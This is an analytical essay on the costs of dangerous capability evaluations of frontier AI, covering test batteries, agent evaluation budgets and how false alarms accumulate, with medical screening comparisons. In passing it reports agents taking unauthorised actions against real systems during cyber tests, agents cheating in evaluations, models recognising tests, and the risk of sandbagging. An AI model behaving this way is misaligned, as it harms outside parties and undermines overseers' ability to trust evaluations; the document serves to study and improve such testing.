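# The hidden costs of adding dangerous capability tests to AI evaluations

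## What a set of dangerous capability tests does, and why one more looks cheap

Dangerous capability tests measure whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm or could cause it on its own. AI developers run these tests on frontier models, the most advanced of the day, before deciding whether and how to release them. Government institutes and independent groups run further tests. Most of the effort goes into three areas: help with biological and chemical weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the ability to automate AI research, which could make AI development too fast for people to respond to. A battery is the full set of tests that a model goes through before a release decision.

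Adding one more test to a battery may take little work, since the model already exists and the test may take only days, and it might catch something the others missed. The full burden also includes any further tests, restrictions and delays that the result leads to, some of which will follow from false alarms.

### From a score to a release decision

The Virology Capabilities Test, a typical biology test, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts averaged 22% on it. For cyberattack, British and American government institutes tested two earlier models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on Cybench before their release. Cybench is a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. The hardest take people days, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. For AI research,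 the independent evaluator METR built RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on machine learning research tasks.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the process behind dangerous capability tests in four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activities, then try to get the model to perform these tasks. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as delaying release until the risk has been dealt with.

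Each test has an alarm line, a score at which the testers treat the result as a warning. A result that crosses this line is a positive. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability in the real world at which a developer has said that it needs stronger safeguards. No formula converts positives into a crossed threshold, so in the last step somebody has to judge whether a given set of positives means that the model has crossed one.

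Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, gives a worked example. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic uses five automated tests to help judge whether a model has reached these thresholds.

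| Automated test | Threshold | Alarm line | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks (two) | CB-1 | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening of orders | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence prediction and design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Above the line |
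| Predicting which modified viral shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above the line |

Four of the five came out positive. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, while admitting that it could not be fully confident, and applied the matching safeguards. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, a bounty for people who report ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic then released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra blocks in biology and cybersecurity, and let vetted users apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser blocks.

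Applying the higher threshold, CB-2, took considerable judgement. Both CB-2 tests were positive, yet Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. It relied on red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate the results. They found few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch, and none rated the model as equal to a world-leading expert. Anthropic still restricted access to some research biology as a precaution.

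Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, finds this way of deciding too loose. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the next model's card, he called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He still agreed with the decision on CB-2 and thought that most such decisions turn out well.

### How large a battery is in late 2026

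The battery for Mythos 5.1 contains about sixteen families of tests. Seven concern chemical and biological weapons: the five automated ones, the red teaming, and an exercise in which biologists worked with the model against a hypothetical crop disease. Five concern autonomy and AI research, including an index of general capability, measures of how much the model speeds up Anthropic's own work, and outside testing by METR. The remaining four are cyber tests. The total depends somewhat on how the tests are grouped, and a single family can include many runs. For example, Anthropic ran the viral shell test under five sets of conditions with eight attempts at each, or forty runs for one model.

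OpenAI's sets of tests are similar. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts tests by the threshold they inform and adds a group of "informational" assessments in each of its three risk areas. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests for a single life-science model, one of which has the same name as Anthropic's viral shell test.

Most releases come with new tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out three: predicting the outcome of unpublished experiments, inventing methods in computational biology, and running a simulated laboratory for what would be weeks of work. OpenAI added the laboratory test before it had set a threshold for a worrying result.

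Developers also drop tests. Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. This is called saturation, which happens when models score so high that a test can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA screening test, because it doubts that a good score means the designed DNA would work in a living cell.

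Outside groups add their own measurements. In early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security startup Gray Swan, had 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in nine risk areas and covered 78 models. Several of these benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards resist attack, or how often an agent cheats at ordinary work. A model can do badly on both without being able to help build a weapon, so the 17 shouldn't be added to the 16 above. Coverage also varies by model, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out a day later.

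### Four numbers that describe a test

A test can go wrong in two ways: it can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Medicine has standard terms for how often each happens, and they apply equally to one test and to a whole battery. Suppose that developers test 100 models for one capability, with these invented results:

| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
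| Flagged | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Cleared | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of tested models that have the capability, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those models that the test flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of models without the capability that the test clears, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The other nine models without the capability, which the test flagged, are false alarms.

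After a positive result, a developer needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged model truly has the capability. Here it is 9 of 18, or 50%. The test is right about nine in ten times for both dangerous and harmless models, but half of its positives are false because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

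Evaluators can rule a capability out by showing that a model lacks it, or rule it in by showing that the model has it. To rule it out, they need a test with high sensitivity, meaning a task that any dangerous model would pass, so that failure is reassuring. To rule it in, they need a test with high specificity, meaning a task so hard and realistic that only a dangerous model would pass.

A low score rules out a danger only under certain assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart name three for existing models. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, which depends on prompting, tools and further training. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps defend these assumptions when the concern is human misuse, but see no clear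 way to do so for a system that acts on its own and may find routes people have not considered.

Many current results are inconclusive. Once a model passes the easier tasks, its developer can no longer rule the capability out, and may have no test hard enough to show that the model has it. Anthropic describes both of its CB-2 tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A low score would have been good evidence of safety, but Mythos 5.1 scored high on both, which leaves the question open.

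The developer's rules determine what happens next. If they require a capability to be ruled out, an unclear result counts as a positive. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions at first. By November it had gone further and placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

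Anthropic handled one unclear result differently. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards was tested on running influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 also puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card.

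### The case for adding tests

Adding another test to a battery looks cheap. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and governments, estimates in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that running evaluations is often only a small fraction of the total effort, perhaps 10%. Most of the work is designing a test and interpreting the results, so once a good test exists, running it on the next model looks like a small addition. Even building a test costs little compared with the value of the decisions that depend on it. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for such work, while Apollo expected test results to affect deployment decisions worth billions. Training a frontier model also costs far more than a typical test, although running costs are not always trivial.

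Advocates also point to gaps in testing. Apollo found broad agreement among developers, institutes and other evaluators that every risk area has far fewer tests than it needs, so existing tests are only spot checks. It expected this "evals gap" to widen because more capable models can do more things that need testing, and because each test becomes more complex as models move from answering questions to carrying out long tasks.

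Open Philanthropy called for harder tests in early 2025. It said that existing benchmarks covered only some of the risks and were often too easy, and that some were already close to saturation. It wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence of danger, with tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. The tests were to cover AI research, cyberattack, adapting quickly to hostile surroundings, and undermining human oversight. Anthropic's abandoned AI research tests show that the worry about saturation was well founded.

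The most important argument for adding a test is that a missed capability could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm may delay a product by some months. Someone who accepts this will put up with many false alarms to avoid one miss, and can make the argument formal by assigning a number to the harm from each kind of error.

A recent case supports the advocates. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's outer layer of filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. The full set of production safeguards had held throughout, so the weakness was in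 a second layer of defence, and the test concerned refusals more than ability. Still, an outside group found a real weakness within weeks, and OpenAI fixed it before release.

All this makes a good case for better and harder tests. It makes a weaker case for adding more tests to one battery, because it counts only the cost of building and running each test. Apollo also noted that a crossed threshold can require months of work on safeguards and may lose a developer investment. These losses are justified when the alarm is true, but a false alarm causes much the same losses with little benefit.

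### What medical screening can and cannot teach

Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades in screening programmes, which give a quick test to large numbers of people, most of them healthy. Those who test positive get a slower, more expensive and more accurate test to confirm the result. Researchers can follow the patients for years to count the false alarms and measure how the follow-up affected people. AI testing has no comparable record, so medicine is a useful source of measured effects, although the comparison has limits.

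Dangerous capability tests have far fewer subjects than screening programmes, which test millions of people. Gray Swan's tracker covers 78 models from all developers, and many of these are closely related, such as successive versions of one model. Such small numbers leave a test's accuracy very uncertain. Suppose a test flagged all of five models known to be dangerous. A test that catches only 55% of dangerous models would do the same about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Evaluators seldom have even five such models, because the surest proof that a model can help build a weapon would be someone building one with its help.

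Capabilities also grow quickly. Mythos 5.1 appeared on September 1, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9. In one biology exercise, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 results without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. Evaluators therefore cannot treat prevalence as a fixed background rate, as doctors roughly can for many diseases over a few years. A clean result can also go out of date without any change to the model, if users find better tools or ways of prompting it.

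The third difference has no real parallel in medicine: a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The audit covered conduct, not weapons knowledge or hacking skill, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little estimate of how far such awareness changes what the model does, so it is unclear how much it would distort a capability score.

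A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and the test would then miss a dangerous capability the model has. Anthropic found no instance of this when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. Models did, however, refuse some dangerous requests because of their safety training, which lowers their scores, so Anthropic ran several of the biology tests on a version without that training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. If a model deliberately does badly whenever it recognises a test, adding more tests it recognises will do little to raise the sensitivity of the battery.

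## What it costs to run the tests

In 2024, Apollo Research estimated that running a test takes perhaps 10% of the total effort. Much of the cost of running tests now comes from testing agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. In a question-and-answer test, the model writes an answer and a program marks it. An agent works through a task in many steps, and the evaluator pays for every step, including those that make no progress.

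### The price of one pass

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, gathers prices for many such tests in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts, using nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 an attempt and about $500 for each model on each benchmark, but costs vary widely. One pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, cost $7.80 with the cheapest agent and $2,829 with the most expensive.

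| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| RE-Bench | Seven machine learning research tasks | $140 to $840 (hire of chips only) |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

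The last three are the closest to dangerous capability tests, since they measure skill at AI research. They are expensive because the agent has to train models or run experiments, which takes hours on specialised chips however fast the agent itself runs.

A high price does not guarantee a good measurement. One agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. Much of the difference can come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. A $22,000 study cited by Hugging Face compared setups and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities want the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would look for a good scaffold too. They therefore have to pay to test several scaffolds to find a good one.

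### Why repeated runs multiply the bill

The $40,000 paid for a single run for each model and benchmark. Agents' results vary between runs, so a single run can mislead. An agent that succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, and the evaluator may conclude that it lacks the ability. Over eight independent attempts, it will succeed at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). An attacker can usually try again too, so the 94% figure is closer to the real danger.

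Evaluators may also want to know how reliable the agent is. On τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, Hugging Face estimates, and running PaperBench eight times would cost more than $75,000 for one agent. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

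The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has released a tool that reduces costs by continuing a test only where the results are still uncertain. Evaluators can also drop some benchmark items, although this saves far less on agent tests than on question-and-answer tests.

### Stronger models need larger budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or chunks of text, an agent may use on each attempt. The limit used to matter little, because agents got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the testing company Irregular, found that models from around November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

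AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its regular series of cyber results. It fixed the limit to keep the results comparable over time, but acknowledges that the limit understates what frontier models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the effect on each model's time horizon, defined as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours.

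An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A low token limit is therefore most likely to cut off the longest tasks, which are often the most relevant to serious harm. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

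With the 2.5-million-token limit, AISI found that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. The number of tokens an agent needs is proportional to the length of the task raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so as a rough estimate, the token budget for tasks at the edge of the models' ability would multiply by 3.5 to 6 each year. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, which would slow this growth. But AISI also found that the time horizon rises faster when it allows larger budgets, which would speed it up.

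A test with too small a token budget is more likely to miss a model's capabilities. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to change whether it crosses a capability threshold. A larger budget doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Gains seem strongest where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, so a biology test with only written answers may need a much smaller budget.

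So far the costs are modest. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A suite of 100 tasks with five attempts at each would cost around $5,000 per model. Longer tasks would cost much more. In one outside test of rebuilding existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. At a similar price per token, an attempt of that length would cost at least $200, and the same suite at least $100,000.

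The main reason to spend heavily on testing what a model can do at a price few attackers would pay is that the price may soon fall. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. A dangerous task that costs an agent $1,000 in tokens today might cost $110 in a year's time, or as little as $1. If evaluators set the budget by what attackers can afford now, their results will soon be out of date.

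Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, and was unsure whether prices would keep falling as fast as they had been. Even if they do, evaluators benefit less than users because they have to keep testing the newest models at current prices.

### Graders, volunteers and staff

A program can easily check whether an agent found a hidden piece of text, but judging a long piece of research takes more work. PaperBench breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 criteria, and Hugging Face estimates that marking them all with a small model costs $1,320. Using a stronger model would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice the $8,000 spent on the agent's attempts. In biology, evaluators often need human specialists, as Anthropic did for its red teaming.

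Human participants add to the cost. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours of skilled work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, while the chips for one pass by an agent cost at most $840. But METR can reuse the human scores when it tests the next model.

A trial of how much a model helps people is harder to reuse. Evaluators give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare their work. A new model needs a new trial, or at least a new group. Wages alone would come to $160,000 for 40 participants working for a week at the same assumed rate. A slow trial may also finish after the model it tested has been replaced.

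Building tests also takes staff time, and by late 2024 AISI had spent thousands of hours on its evaluation suites. The materials can be expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that the computing for larger security tests was becoming too expensive for outside groups. Realistic tests may also need undisclosed software flaws, and Axios noted that evaluators have to compete for these with buyers around the world.

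Evaluators then have little time to use a test before models saturate it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. AISI has had a similar experience with its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests attack skills. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed one of them for the first time, and it then built a series of harder ones. By December 1, two models had solved the hardest of these in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If a test takes 2,000 hours to build and evaluators run only ten models on it before it saturates, the building work averages 200 hours per model.

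Someone also has to check that the scores are valid. In one section of the original τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Automated tools can search the run records, but people still have to decide whether a suspicious success should count.

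### Days before a release

A developer can run many tests at the same time on its own computers. Adding another test delays the release only if it takes longer than the slowest of the others, or if it takes up staff time that the others need.

Outside evaluators have less time and more limited access. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Axios reports that some groups get only days where they once had weeks, and that they often share a single access point that limits how fast they can use the model. The cyber suite described above has 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so it would need 25 billion tokens if every attempt used the maximum. At a hypothetical limit of two million tokens a minute, that would take almost nine days even if nobody else were using the access point, and the delay would be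 a bigger problem than the $5,000 bill.

Under a fixed deadline, an additional test takes time from the others. To make room, the evaluator can run fewer attempts at each task, lower the token budget or skip a follow-up. Any of these can make the battery less sensitive, even though it contains more tests.

Starting tests earlier would ease the pressure. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside groups have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees, partly because some dangers arise long before release. Working this way takes far more time and trust. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot of such work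 and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite finding.

Testers may also get no access at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, but AISI later published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, several organisations found that agents under cyber evaluation had acted on real systems outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detailed account of the consequences. AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, although in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

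AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off to measure the most the models could do. This had been common practice among evaluators. The rate of ten runs in 122 therefore doesn't show how often such things happen in cyber tests generally, let alone in ordinary use. The exercise was also unusually hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve by the intended route.

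The clean-up took much longer than the test. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the first alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Staff then reviewed all the runs, contacted the people affected, began an audit of earlier evaluations and planned an outside review by METR. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It needed about nine weeks to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During that time, several teams tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

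Developers faced similar problems. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. In August, OpenAI paused a form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments, and its largest planned run remained on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown partly to the break-in and partly to early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, which might have slowed the company down anyway. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

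At Meta, a model reached an outside system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to a news story that US Rep. Lieu's office reposted. Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations in October after its models had targeted government websites, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

Before these incidents, AISI had never seen deception and autonomous action appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it would rather discover this in a test than after a release. Much of the new security work will also be useful in later tests. But the precautions have a lasting drawback. Real attackers have internet access, so an agent tested without it may do worse than it would in their hands. Evaluators who want both safety and realism have to build convincing substitutes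 for the internet.

### Which tests are cheap

Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million. The leaderboard's $40,000 is less than 0.1% of that, and eight passes would be less than 1%. The computing for one more test therefore adds very little to a developer's costs. A two-week pause in training probably costs more than many such tests, though how much more depends on whether the company can use its chips for other work.

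Universities and small non-profits have no training budget from which to pay for tests. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three passes each, would cost more than $150,000. Hugging Face argues that prices like this leave much of the testing to the companies that build the models. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for the same runs, because most of them publish only a final score, without the detailed records that others could reuse.

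Repeating an existing question-and-answer test on a new model is cheap if a program can mark the answers, as with the Virology Capabilities Test. Most agent tests that a developer runs on its own computers, sealed off from the internet, are also cheap, as long as the test already exists and still separates strong models from weak ones. Trials with human participants, specialist grading, and new tests that models may outgrow within months are not cheap. A single bad run of a cyber test with live internet access can stop an institute's most important work for weeks. Most runs cost a few dollars and cause no trouble, so these tests can look cheap for a long time.

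## How false alarms add up as tests are added

Even a test that takes few resources to run can raise a false alarm. If one positive result is enough to start further work, a harmless model avoids that work only if no test flags it by mistake, and each added test makes that less likely.

### How the chance grows

Suppose each test wrongly flags 5% of the models that lack a dangerous capability, and the tests err independently. A harmless model passes one test with probability 0.95, two with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and k tests with probability 0.95ᵏ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ for any false alarm rate a.

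| False alarm rate of each test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The average number of false alarms is k times a, which is two for 40 tests at 5%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at 5%, which produce three false findings on average even when there is nothing to find.

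The chance of a false alarm depends on the total number of test runs, which can be far higher than the number of tests. A developer may run each test on several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Running ten tests on four checkpoints makes 40 runs, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 40% with one checkpoint to 87% with four. This assumes that errors are independent across runs. Successive checkpoints are closely related, so a faulty test may go wrong on all four or on none, and the true chance would then be lower than 87%.

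False alarms from repeated mammograms add up at close to the rate the formula gives. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed almost three million examinations of about 900,000 American women. A yearly digital mammogram gave a false alarm 8.2% of the time. If ten examinations at that rate were independent, 57.5% of women would have at least one false alarm. Ho and colleagues estimated 56.3%. For women screened every two years, the estimate was 38.1%. A newer three-dimensional method lowered the false alarm rate by 1.4 percentage points for each yearly examination, and the difference grew to 6.7 points over ten years.

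Adding one more kind of test can also have a large effect. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, applied the formula to healthy Americans who follow national screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases throughout their lives. They estimated that 85.5% of women in the baseline group would have at least one false alarm, compared with 38.9% of men. The figure rises to 74.2% for men who also choose routine prostate tests. Each prostate test has a false alarm rate of 10.2%, so about eight tests are enough to cause this increase. These figures were calculated by assuming that test results are independent, not measured by following patients.

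### A trial that counted false alarms

The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial did follow its participants. *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening* (Croswell, Kramer and colleagues, 2009) covers 68,436 people aged 55 to 74 in the trial's screening group. Each person could have up to 14 tests in three years, four of them in the first round. Men and women both had chest X-rays and flexible sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the lower bowel with a camera. Men also had rectal examinations and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, while women had ultrasound scans and a blood test for ovarian cancer. The researchers counted a positive as false if the person still had no diagnosis of that cancer three years later.

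| Estimated risk | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm after 4 tests | 36.7% | 26.2% |
| At least one false alarm after 14 tests | 60.4% | 48.8% |
| Invasive procedure because of a false alarm, after 4 tests | 17.2% | 12.3% |
| Invasive procedure because of a false alarm, after 14 tests | 28.5% | 22.1% |

The number of false alarms a test raises is a poor guide to the harm they do, because some tests led to much worse invasive procedures than others. These procedures ranged from a camera examination under sedation to major surgery. Sigmoidoscopy raised the most false alarms, and 13,425 people had at least one. More than half of them had a biopsy or a similar procedure, but only 12 had major surgery. The ultrasound scan gave false alarms to only 2,310 women, but 874 of them had major surgery, which could include removal of the ovaries or womb.

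The figures for 14 tests are estimates, because many people skipped some of their tests. In the tests people took, 50.9% of men and 35.3% of women had at least one false alarm. Croswell and colleagues assumed a constant risk for the missed tests. Baker and Kramer (2008), in *Estimating the cumulative risk of a false-positive*, instead let the risk vary with the kind of test and got 60.5% for men. Croswell and colleagues got 57.2% when they tried a version of that method on their own data, so the choice of model makes a small difference.

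The definition of the disease matters about as much. The researchers counted advanced precancerous growths in the bowel as true positives. Counting only cancer would have raised the share of men with a false alarm from 50.9% to 53.5%, and counting every precancerous growth, however small, would have lowered it to 46.6%.

Croswell and colleagues proposed that guidelines should weigh the risks and benefits of a whole screening programme rather than of each test separately. By that standard, an AI developer would have to justify a new test by how it changes the risks and benefits of the full set of tests.

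### When tests make the same mistakes

The formula overstates the chance of a false alarm if several tests tend to go wrong on the same people. In the PLCO results, among men who took each kind of test, 10.4% had at least one false alarm from the PSA test, 15.0% from the rectal examination, 18.6% from the chest X-ray and 26.8% from sigmoidoscopy. If these false alarms had been independent, the share of men with at least one would have been 1 − (0.896 × 0.850 × 0.814 × 0.732), or about 55%. The observed share was 50.9%. For women, the same calculation gives 38%, compared with 35.3% observed. The comparison is only approximate because slightly different numbers of people took each test, but the overlap between kinds of test looks modest.

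False alarms were concentrated in fewer people than chance would predict. The participants had about 49,900 false alarms between them, or an average of 0.73 each. If these had fallen at random, about 52% of people would have had at least one, and about 450 people would have had four or more. The actual figures were 43% and 2,549. This is partly because some people took more tests than others. Croswell and colleagues also suspect that some healthy people have a lasting, harmless abnormality that screening picks up.

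Overlap between tests changes how false alarms are spread, but not their average number. Suppose ten AI tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, and half of that rate comes from a shared cause that sets off all ten together. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 25%, compared with 40% if the tests were independent. But there is also a 2.5% chance that all ten will go off at once on a harmless model, which would look like overwhelming evidence of danger.

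AI tests may overlap more than medical ones because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in *benchmark correlations* and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median is still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single general factor accounts for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90% for five benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on a benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge also rise closely with general capability.

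These correlations probably exaggerate the overlap for any one generation of models. Epoch AI warns that benchmark results spanning many years will correlate simply because new models beat old ones at almost everything. There are also exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a near-zero correlation between a coding benchmark and a benchmark of hard general knowledge. Most of the agreement also reflects real differences in ability rather than error. It leads to shared false alarms only when general ability pushes a model's scores past several alarm thresholds while the model still lacks something essential to the danger, such as practical laboratory judgement.

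Tests of how a model behaves overlap much less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran agent safety benchmarks that measure different things, including whether a model carries out harmful tasks and whether it obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Across 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Two of the benchmarks seemed negatively correlated when only seven models were compared (−0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 with all 18. So an evaluator with only a handful of comparable models can't say with much confidence how much the tests in a battery overlap.

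### Where AI tests go wrong

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of AI testing that leaves out false alarms. It assumes that a test for a level of danger the AI has not reached always comes out negative. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high, and adding a test cannot make it worse. Real tests can give false alarms, and a single one can make the estimate too high.

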